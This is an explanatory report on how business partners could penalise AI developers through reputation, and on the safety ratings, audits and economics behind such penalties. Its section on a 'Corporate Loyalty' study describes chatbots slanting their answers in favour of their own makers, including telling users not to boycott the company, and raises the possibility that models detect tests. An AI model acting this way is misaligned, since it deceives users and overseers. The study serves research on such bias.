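# Supply-chain reputation sanctions on AI developers and the coordination problems they face

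## What is a reputation sanction in the AI supply chain?

A reputation sanction is a penalty that a company's business partners impose because of how the company behaves. They refuse to deal with it, charge it more, or attach conditions. In the AI industry the target would be an AI developer, meaning a company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies buy chips, rent data centres, raise money, take out insurance, and sell to businesses, governments and the public. Any of these suppliers, funders, insurers or customers could in principle penalise a developer with a reputation for carelessness.

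Whether they would do so depends partly on who would be harmed. If a chatbot leaks a bank's customer records, the bank suffers and has good reason to look for another supplier. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims probably never did business with the developer. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. Most of the catastrophic risks people associate with AI are externalities, so a partner that considers only its own interest may have little reason to charge for them.

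### Who depends on whom

The supply chain is the network of organisations that a developer depends on, from the makers of its chips to the users of its products. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible. The organisation that receives those inputs is downstream. Many companies are both. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells a chatbot.

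Chip designers and chip factories are furthest upstream. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, puts Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90 percent. The Dutch company ASML supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use to print those chips. The primer relies on literature from 2021 and 2022 for this part of the chain, so the shares may have changed.

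The cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud run the data centres in which most developers train and operate their models. They meter every customer's usage to bill for it, and they can cut off access in real time. A chip maker cannot cut off access to chips it has already delivered. Developers also need data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which provide labelled examples and expert-written material. Curl and Rozenshtein cite a market profile in which Scale AI and Surge AI form a duopoly serving roughly a dozen leading laboratories.

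Investors provide capital, and insurers take on part of the risk. The downstream parties are the firms that build applications on a developer's models, the businesses and public agencies that buy them, and finally the individual users.

To find out how these parties connect, Cen and colleagues collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract every relationship reported in them. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations. They then ranked the better-connected ones by how far upstream they sit. In supply relationships, TSMC ranked first, followed by the chip company Groq, several operators of computing infrastructure, and the chip designer Broadcom. US federal agencies, the US military, Uber and Salesforce were near the bottom. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections.

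The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80 percent of all ties, and about 85 percent in computing and hardware. The hardware part of the network contains 740 companies, but its ties are as concentrated as they would be if 18 companies shared them equally.

These figures give only a rough picture of the industry. The documents came from English-language Google searches that started from 36 model providers, so coverage is thin beyond the large developers, and private deals are missing. The researchers counted reported relationships, and they expect that weighting these by revenue would show even more concentration.

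Companies in this network often invest in AI developers that they also supply or buy from, so a partner that punishes a developer would hurt its own investment. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, with Microsoft as an investor throughout and one company supplying the other in 39 of those months. Salesforce's venture arm has invested in Anthropic, and Salesforce offers Anthropic's models to its customers.

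### What counts as a reputation sanction

In *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, the legal scholar Edward Iacobucci (2014) distinguishes reputational sanctions from deliberate punishment. A reputational sanction arises purely from self-interest, when partners learn something about a wrongdoer and conclude that dealing with it is less worthwhile than they had thought. For example, a hospital might drop a developer after finding out that it hid failed tests, because the hospital fears that its own patients will be harmed next. In deliberate punishment, a partner refuses to deal with the wrongdoer even though the relationship would still be profitable, either out of principle or because others expect it to refuse.

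*Reputational Regulation* (Parella, 2018) uses the term more widely, to include consumer boycotts that name and shame a company. The wider usage suits AI, because a partner who refuses business over a risk to strangers is often punishing the developer deliberately. But Iacobucci's distinction still matters for predicting what partners will do. Several of the empirical studies that Iacobucci reviews find significant losses only where the wrongdoer harmed its own trading partners, and not where it harmed third parties or the public. On this evidence, a firm loses business for cheating its own investors but mostly not for money laundering. If the same holds in AI, partners will punish leaks and unreliable products far more readily than risks to the world at large.

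A legal penalty, which a state imposes for breaking a rule, is one of three things that can cost a developer money without being a reputation sanction. Legal penalties and reputation sanctions often occur together. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Law and Economics of Blacklisting* (2022) explains that when the US Commerce Department blacklists a company, the listing directly restricts what the company can buy from American suppliers, but also damages its reputation and makes credit harder to get. The restriction is a legal penalty, which sets off a reputation sanction when a bank decides to lend the company less. Parella argues that lawsuits can have the same effect, since they make information about a company public whatever the court decides.

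Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, a cost that would otherwise fall on others. But Curl and Rozenshtein note that it is hard to show who caused what when several companies are involved, and that the harm from a very large disaster can exceed what the defendant is able to pay. A business partner can refuse to deal with a developer before any harm has occurred and without proving causation to a court, but the refusal does not compensate victims. Companies list the two dangers together, as in a corporate filing quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which warns that problems with AI "may result in reputational harm and increased liability exposure".

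A customer who switches to a rival because its model is cheaper or writes better code is not imposing a reputation sanction, even though the developer loses as much revenue as it would from a sanction. The difference is the customer's reason for leaving. That difference is less clear when careless conduct also makes the product worse, and the developer may learn nothing about safety from a customer who leaves without explanation.

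### Five links from conduct to consequence

A reputation sanction changes behaviour only at the end of a chain of events. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar "action cycle" for laws that force organisations to disclose information, in which users must notice the information and act on it, and the organisations must then notice what users did and respond. For an AI developer, the chain has five links.

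1. **Conduct.** Developers must differ in something that matters for safety, such as how thoroughly they test a model before release. If all of them cut the same corner, a partner has nobody better to turn to.
2. **Observation.** Someone outside the company has to find out.
3. **Rating.** Someone has to turn the facts into a judgement that non-experts can compare across companies. A published grade or score of this kind is a safety rating.
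4. **Response.** A partner must refuse, raise its price or add a condition.
5. **Loss.** The developer must notice the loss and expect it to exceed what carelessness saves.

In Iacobucci's model, a firm complies with a rule when C < pF + L, where C is the cost of complying, p the chance of getting caught, F the fine, and L the later profit the firm would lose through a worse reputation. Suppose thorough testing costs a developer $50 million and the expected fine for skipping it is $10 million. The developer will then test only if L is more than $40 million. If partners never learn of the conduct, or cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, L is zero and only the expected fine gives the developer a reason to test.

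Fung and colleagues describe a case in which the chain failed at several steps. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and that some hospitals were ten times safer than others. It recommended publishing serious errors so that hospitals would compete on safety. The state disclosure systems had little effect. Observation failed because few people are present when an error happens. Rating was difficult because it took expert judgement to tell an error from an unavoidable bad outcome. Even a good report card drew little response, because patients went on choosing hospitals by their doctors' advice, within the limits of their insurance.

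The success story in the same paper is the hygiene grade (A, B or C) that Los Angeles County restaurants have had to display in their windows since the late 1990s. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later redid the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses, and the health effect did not hold up. Grades for AI developers could likewise influence customers and lead firms to seek better grades without making anybody safer.

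In AI, observation and rating currently seem to be the weak steps. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that investment in responsible practice goes unrewarded because consumers do not know about it and investors cannot appraise it, even those who say they value it. Business customers also find it extremely difficult to evaluate the risks fully, according to commentators cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), because the systems are complex, developers reveal little about training data, and models change fast. Customers can see the reputation of a firm, or of the whole industry, more easily than the quality of a particular product. One developer's accident could therefore reduce business for its careful rivals too, which weakens the reward for being careful.

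### Four market mechanisms

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes four channels through which partners in other industries already price risk, and gives a case for each.

Insurance works through premiums and exclusions. When insurers raised prices for commercial property in disaster-prone areas, owners put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better terms. Auditing gives outsiders a verified account of a company's practices. After security flaws in Zoom's video calls came to light during the pandemic, the company hired outside security firms to examine its systems and introduced end-to-end encryption. In procurement, a large buyer writes safety requirements into its contracts, as NASA did with its Apollo contractors. Due diligence is the investigation investors carry out before they commit money. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost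 the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and cut its market value by 55 percent, and investors then pressed it for much fuller disclosure of its risks.

All four mechanisms depend on information, so Tomei and colleagues want developers to disclose standardised facts about their models, such as the results of adversarial testing and how much computing power goes to safety work. They write the value of an AI investment to a market actor as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns could vary, and λ is the actor's aversion to risk. Evidence that a developer is erratic raises σ(X) and makes the investment less attractive. Poor information can distort λ in either direction, making investors too timid or too bold.

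The formula also shows a limit of the approach, because E(X) counts private returns and leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately includes it. The case studies are consistent with this. An insurer pays for the damaged building, Zoom's own users had their calls exposed, and NASA stood to lose its own crews. BP's spill did hurt strangers, but much of the cost reached shareholders through clean-up bills and legal settlements. Partners in these four cases never penalized a company for endangering third parties without being prompted by law. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that market forces alone may not adequately protect society, and they present the mechanisms as a complement to regulation.

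### Why partners might wait for one another

A partner that does care about outsiders faces a further difficulty, a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted than if none did, but conflicting interests get in the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* illustrates this with David Hume's classic example from 1739–40. Two neighbours who share a boggy meadow can easily agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours will probably never manage it, because each looks for an excuse to leave the digging to the rest. A neighbour who enjoys the dry meadow without having dug is a free rider. If all the neighbours are willing to dig but turn up on different days, they have only a coordination problem, which better information solves.

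Villages get their ditches dug partly through norms, which are rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Disapproval also takes effort, because somebody has to confront the shirker or refuse to lend him a spade. A villager who digs his own share but leaves that unpleasant job to others is a second-order free rider.

A cloud provider that turned away a reckless developer would lose the contract, while its competitors and the public would share whatever safety resulted. Iacobucci notes that this problem affects deliberate punishment but not refusals that partners make for their own benefit. The number of potential sanctioners also matters. One subscriber among millions can reasonably think that cancelling will change nothing, but TSMC can't assume the same about refusing to supply a developer. The few firms at the top of the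 chain are more like the two neighbours in Hume's example, who can agree to drain a shared meadow, than the thousand who can't.

Studies of how people punish strangers give some reason for caution about reputation sanctions. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) reports a field experiment on whether people would confront someone who had broken a norm, or withhold help from that person. People were no more likely to do either when the violation was worse, and they worried more about retaliation. *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* found that the risk of retaliation also affects whether people punish directly or indirectly. Companies have lawyers and contracts to protect them, but a supplier thinking of cutting off one of its largest customers still has reason to fear retaliation,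 starting with the loss of that customer's next order.

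## Can a business partner rely on the safety ratings of AI developers?

A bank that wants to avoid careless AI developers can't inspect their laboratories, so it has to rely on what others have found. Several groups publish free safety ratings. The ratings measure different things, and each has weaknesses that matter to a partner who might drop a supplier over a bad grade.

### How the ratings are made

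The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, updates twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned.

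Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the winter edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

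| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
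| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F (0.33) |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in the winter, so a modest improvement was enough to lift Meta. xAI's score changed much more. Reviewers criticised gaps in its testing and cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. The company also left the questionnaire unanswered for the first time.

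The reviewers were also troubled by broken promises. Many developers publish a safety framework, which states which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks used to include a pledge to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped that pledge, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. If every developer may relax its standards when the others do, they can all end up with weaker standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the weakened pledges as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

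The retreat hardly shows in the overall scores, so a partner who looked only at those would have missed it. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change of policy "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's overall score only fell from 2.67 to 2.66.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates AI companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The researchers scored each criterion on a seven-step scale from 0 to 100 percent, gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", and weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance. Anthropic scored 34 percent,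 OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere 8 percent, the lowest score. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026.

Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone, scoring seven companies on criteria such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting models from theft. He weighted each criterion by its importance for safety and by how informative it is, and he describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". In the forum discussion *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader dismissed the percentages as guesswork. Stein-Perlman also had doubts about the numbers, but thought they were much better than nothing and better than any available alternative. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores are now more than a year old.

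Academics at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose, not how safe they are. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. IBM got 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell from 58 to 41 in a year. The team had made several indicators stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), which may explain some of the fall.

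Two ratings from December 2026 test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when a user tries common tricks to get round a refusal. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on a tracker of how models behave when they act on their own as agents. Results varied widely, and the worst came from models whose weights anyone can download. Tests like these don't depend on a company's paperwork, but a partner can't learn from them how well the developer guards its models against theft, or who inside the company could stop a dangerous release.

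### Meta or Google DeepMind?

The ratings sometimes differ on which of two companies is safer. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. A business partner that refuses to deal with any developer scoring below a fixed minimum of, for example, 10 percent would accept Meta under SaferAI's rating but reject it under AI Lab Watch's.

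| Minimum score | Dropped under SaferAI's scores | Dropped under AI Lab Watch's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | neither | Meta |
| 20% | neither | Meta |
| 21% | Google DeepMind | both |
| 25% | both | both |

If a partner requires a score of at least 20 percent, Meta keeps its contract under one rating and loses it under the other. At 21 percent, Meta's results are the same, but Google DeepMind now loses its contract under SaferAI's scores. A partner who wanted to drop only the worse of these two companies would pick a different one depending on which rating it used.

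Stelling and colleagues explain that SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rate different things. SaferAI looks only at what a framework commits the company to do. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also gave credit for published safety research and other work outside the framework. The Future of Life Institute's index is similarly broad and also rates Google DeepMind well above Meta.

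The choice of rating therefore depends on what a partner wants to learn. A partner that plans to hold a developer to its written promises has reason to prefer SaferAI's scores, while one that cares about testing and research already done would do better with a broader index. Either partner should give little weight to a one-point difference. If SaferAI's 65 criteria had equal weight, raising Google DeepMind from 25 to 50 percent on three of them would add about 1.2 points and put it ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about a step like the one from 25 to 50 percent.

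### Where the grades can mislead

Companies don't always keep the promises in their safety frameworks. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary report on a model's tests, although its framework committed it to sharing its evaluation results. An earlier draft of that framework set specific danger thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out. Across 16 companies, average compliance with voluntary commitments was 53 percent, according to an August 2025 study cited in Longterm Wiki's *Lab Behavior & Industry*.

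Developers can also change their promises after they have been graded. Anthropic's score of 34 percent in SaferAI's study is for a framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly, and underrate one that does more than it writes down. They still think written commitments are worth grading, partly because they can have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

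Rating conduct as well as promises doesn't fully solve the problem, because an average can hide trouble in one area behind strengths in another. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out that Anthropic, which came first in the Summer 2026 index, was also facing questions over news reports linking its technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used. Anthropic ranked first even though the reviewers criticised its military work.

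All the company ratings rely heavily on what developers choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute can't verify their statements, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. This is especially hard with Chinese developers, because binding rules and government standards shape their conduct more than voluntary pledges do. The institute therefore gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to read alongside the evidence.

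A company can raise its transparency score just by putting more effort into the rating process. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and discussed them at length with the graders scored considerably higher. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30 percent did. A low score may therefore mean that a company is hiding something, or only that it didn't prepare a report.

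Companies can also try to look good without becoming safer. Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five landed in the middle of the ranking. The researchers suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low place but see little to gain from a high one. If so, a rating puts pressure on a company only until it no longer stands out for a low score. Stelling and colleagues worry that public grading may also encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

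Developers can also game tests of the models themselves. An outside tester normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can read them and could then train its next model to answer them well. A developer could keep the questions secret by giving the tester the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and colleagues, who know of no case in which a developer has done this for a leading model. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Trask and colleagues have tried out a method intended to protect both the questions and the model, so far on one of Google's smaller models.

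Partners may also wonder about the graders' motives. The Future of Life Institute lists the index on its home page beside campaigns such as "Protect What's Human". One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This rewards agreement with a political position, but a developer could handle its models carefully without holding that position. Some reviewers are also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that advocates AI regulation.

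The institute says that independent experts without conflicts of interest assign the grades, and it publishes the evidence they saw. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. The press report *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* attributes the institute's independence to an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin. SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in SaferAI's study with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so readers can check each of G42's scores.

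If graders are too strict with every developer, that matters little to a customer choosing between two of them, but more to one deciding whether to buy from any. No company in the Summer 2026 index scored above a C+, so a partner that required a B could not work with any of them.

Developers score lowest on the most serious risks. Six of the nine companies got an F in what the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the best grade was a D+. In AI Lab Watch's category for preparing against models that secretly undermine their developers' safety measures, scores ranged from 2 to 8 percent. A partner worried about catastrophe can learn from these results that no developer is ready, but very little about which one to avoid.

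Both groups of graders are deliberately demanding. The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade against absolute standards. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, because people may come to expect from AI what they expect from other dangerous industries. They note that a company could reach 54 percent by copying its peers, and they take this as evidence that higher scores are already feasible.

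The ratings support a coarse distinction between the top three developers and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the first three places, in that order, in all three editions of the index since July 2025, with a clear gap below them. Scores further down are much less stable. DeepSeek's went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year. Near a grade boundary, a small change in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it lost 0.03 points, which would have ended a contract that required a C+.

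### What audits would add

An auditor could examine more than the published documents. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts check developers' safety claims with secure access to confidential material, including training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a model can do damage through internal use or theft before any customer sees it. Current outside testing can come late. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

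Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor gets more access to confidential information and examines the organisation more broadly. At level 4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A partner who hears that a developer has "passed an audit" would need to ask at which level and when, since a change to the model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

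A developer usually pays for its own safety audit, which creates a conflict of interest. An auditor that hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on its client, and a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already offered payment to outside testers, which in the institute's view limits the testers' independence. The conflict may soon affect more companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

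Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, and requiring staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a larger market for audits, but that doesn't weaken the case for examining confidential evidence.

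Business partners could help create demand for audits. The paper recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and a large private customer could require them in its contracts. The customer would probably see only a summary of the result, since Brundage and colleagues expect the full report to go to the developer's board and executives and sometimes to a regulator.

### Asking an AI system about its maker

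A purchasing manager might ask a chatbot whether a developer's latest scandal is serious. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether the answer depends on who made the chatbot. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked three models from each company to discuss them, using 25 different prompts. Some prompts asked for context or for a judgement of the company's conduct, and one asked how the user should change their dealings with it. Other AI models scored how favourable the answers were, without being told who had made the model being tested.

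A simple comparison of scores would mislead, because some models are kinder to everybody and some scandals are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the equation

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

where Y is how favourable an answer is and μ is the overall average. The next four terms allow for the particular model (α), news story (β), judge (γ) and prompt (ν), and ε is random variation. The term χ equals +½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company. That leaves θ as the measure of loyalty. A θ of 1 would mean that a model always gave its own maker the best possible treatment and every other company the worst, and 0 would mean no favouritism.

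The estimate was 0.148 for xAI's models, 0.082 for DeepSeek's, 0.047 for Anthropic's and 0.036 for OpenAI's. All four results are far too strong to be chance. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no sign of favouritism. Most of the effects are small on this scale, though no usable model could score close to 1. A single user could not notice the slant.

The most slanted answers read like advice against reputation sanctions. An xAI model, asked about a story that Grok looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question on Israel and Gaza, told the user they didn't need to change their dealings with xAI. An OpenAI model, asked about a report of errors in medical residency applicants' grades, advised the user not to boycott the company. Finke and Casper picked these answers as extreme examples, so the answers don't show how models typically respond.

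The study can't show why the models behave this way. A company might have trained its model to protect the company's reputation, either deliberately or by accident, for instance by training it on text written by employees. Finke and Casper also consider that a model may have developed the tendency by itself. The newest models were the least partial at all four companies where the effect appeared. That could be progress, but newer models may also be better at detecting tests.

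The models used as judges showed no favouritism when the authorship of the answers was hidden. This is somewhat reassuring for graders who use AI to sift evidence. Wan and colleagues did so for six companies, and people reviewed everything the system found. For research on politically charged subjects, Finke and Casper recommend using systems from more than one company, or none at all. A partner investigating a developer could take the same precaution, starting by not using that developer's own model.

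## When is a good reputation worth more than the gain from cutting corners?

A developer that skips a safety test saves money now but risks losing business later. In Iacobucci's inequality, L is the profit the developer would lose from a worse reputation, and its size depends as much on the market as on the misconduct.

The standard account comes from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). They imagine a market where neither courts nor anyone else can enforce promises about quality, and where managers place no value on honesty. Customers can't fully judge a product before they buy it. If a firm cheats them, they can only stop buying from it and warn everyone else. The firm will keep its promise if the present value of the future profit it would lose by cheating exceeds the one-off gain.

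A firm's reputation deters it from cheating only if losing customers would reduce its profit, not just its revenue. If competition has pushed the price down to what a good product costs to make, an honest firm earns no more than its resources could earn elsewhere. It loses nothing if its customers leave, so it cheats. Klein and Leffler show that this happens even if every customer hears about the cheating. Customers foresee it and won't pay for more than the lowest quality, so nobody sells good products, even though customers would be willing to pay the cost of making them.

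The remedy is a price above cost. Cheats benefit from a higher price too, but they collect the extra profit only once, while honest firms collect it in every period. Some price is therefore high enough to keep firms honest, unless cheats can expand their sales enormously. At 5 percent interest, such a price exists as long as a cheat's extra output is less than 20 times what it would have sold honestly. Adam Smith noticed a similar premium in wages in 1776. Goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill, which he attributed to the precious metals in their care.

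### The inequality and a worked example

In Klein and Leffler's basic model, every customer learns of the cheating and leaves. A real business partner may never find out, or may find out and stay. Allowing for both, a developer has a financial reason to be careful when

q × s × V > G

Here q is the chance that partners find out about the shortcut, and s is the share of future profit that the developer loses if they do, because some leave or demand better terms. V is the present value of the future profit that depends on the developer's reputation, and G is the gain from the shortcut. If that profit is R a year forever and the interest rate is r, then V = R/r.

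Suppose a developer's good name brings in $100 million a year in profit and the interest rate is 10 percent. V is then $1,000 million. A shortcut would save the developer $300 million. It has a 50 percent chance of being detected, in which case 20 percent of partners would leave, taking 20 percent of the profit with them. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1,000 million = $100 million. The developer takes the shortcut and expects to come out $200 million ahead, even though its reputation is worth more than three times what the shortcut saves.

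The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | V | q | s | Expected loss | Enough to deter a gain of 300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 100 | no |
| Detection is certain | 1,000 | 100% | 20% | 200 | no |
| 80% of partners leave | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 400 | yes |
| Profit is 400 a year | 4,000 | 50% | 20% | 400 | yes |
| Interest rate is 3% | 3,333 | 50% | 20% | 333 | yes |
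| Partners find out only after five years | 621 | 50% | 20% | 62 | no |
| The business will last only three years | 249 | 50% | 20% | 25 | no |

Even perfect detection isn't enough here, because most partners would stay anyway. The three terms are multiplied, so a very small value of one can cancel out large values of the others. With V at 1,000, the product of q and s has to exceed 0.3, for example with each at about 55 percent.

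The inequality does not include the harm that the shortcut does. This developer therefore has the same incentive to take a shortcut that could cost strangers 10 million dollars as one that could cost them 10 billion, unless the larger harm makes detection more likely, angers more partners or brings a legal penalty. In the example, if the authorities also had a 50 percent chance of catching the developer, a fine of more than 400 would be enough to deter it.

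### What keeps a reputation valuable

Reputation sanctions work best on a developer that expects to be in business for a long time. One that plans to sell itself in three years has little future profit to protect, unless the buyer would pay less for a company with a damaged reputation. Klein and Leffler also assume that a disgraced firm can't return to the industry under a new name. If the founders of a disgraced AI developer could raise money for another one, they would lose less than V.

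A developer's belief that one company will soon take the whole market can shorten its horizon just as much, even if the belief is false. Suppose the developer in the example sees a 20 percent chance each year that a rival will take the market and put it out of business. The present value of its future profit drops from 1,000 to about 267, so even certain detection and the loss of every partner would cost less than the 300 it gains. The same belief also raises G. If the market is worth 10,000 to the winner, and skipping tests improves the developer's chance of winning by five percentage points, the shortcut adds 500 to the expected gain. The winner would also have less to fear from its partners, who would have nowhere else to go.

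Partners can only respond to conduct they can observe and trace to a particular company. Klein and Leffler note that cheating also becomes more tempting when customers forget past cheating, or when new customers who haven't heard about it keep arriving. Detection seems to be rare even in finance, where companies publish audited accounts. De Batz and Kočenda (2023), in *Financial Crime and Punishment*, cite an estimate that American authorities eventually catch and sanction only 3.5 percent of financial misrepresentations. At that rate, the developer in the example would face an expected loss of 35 even if every partner left on discovery.

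Partners also need an alternative supplier. *Supply Chain Disruptions*, by Bermejo, Ghofrani and Villegas-Sanchez, combined data on who supplies whom with reports of environmental and social incidents. Customers were more likely to drop a supplier after bad news about it, particularly if its products were generic and easy to replace. When the products were highly specific, customers often kept the supplier even under pressure. An AI model is like a generic product to a company that can swap it for another developer's in an afternoon, and more like a specific one to a company that has spent a year building its software around it.

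However, close substitutes also push prices down, and a developer that makes no profit has none to lose if customers leave. Reputation therefore works only if customers have good alternatives and prices stay above cost. Klein and Leffler explain how these two conditions can coexist. Firms compete for the extra profit by spending on things they can't resell, such as advertising, and they would lose that investment if customers left. Heavy spending of this kind is therefore a sign that a firm intends to keep its promises. By this reasoning, a developer's spending on its brand reassures customers more than its spending on chips, which it could sell or rent out.

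### Why reputations fade

In Klein and Leffler's model, customers can tell how good a product is once they have used it. Safety is harder to judge, because a careless developer can go years without an accident and a careful one can have bad luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under such conditions no firm can permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that goes against its immediate interest.

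In their model, one long-lived player, here a developer, meets a series of customers. Each customer deals with the developer once but knows the public record. The payoffs in their main example are as follows, with the developer's listed first.

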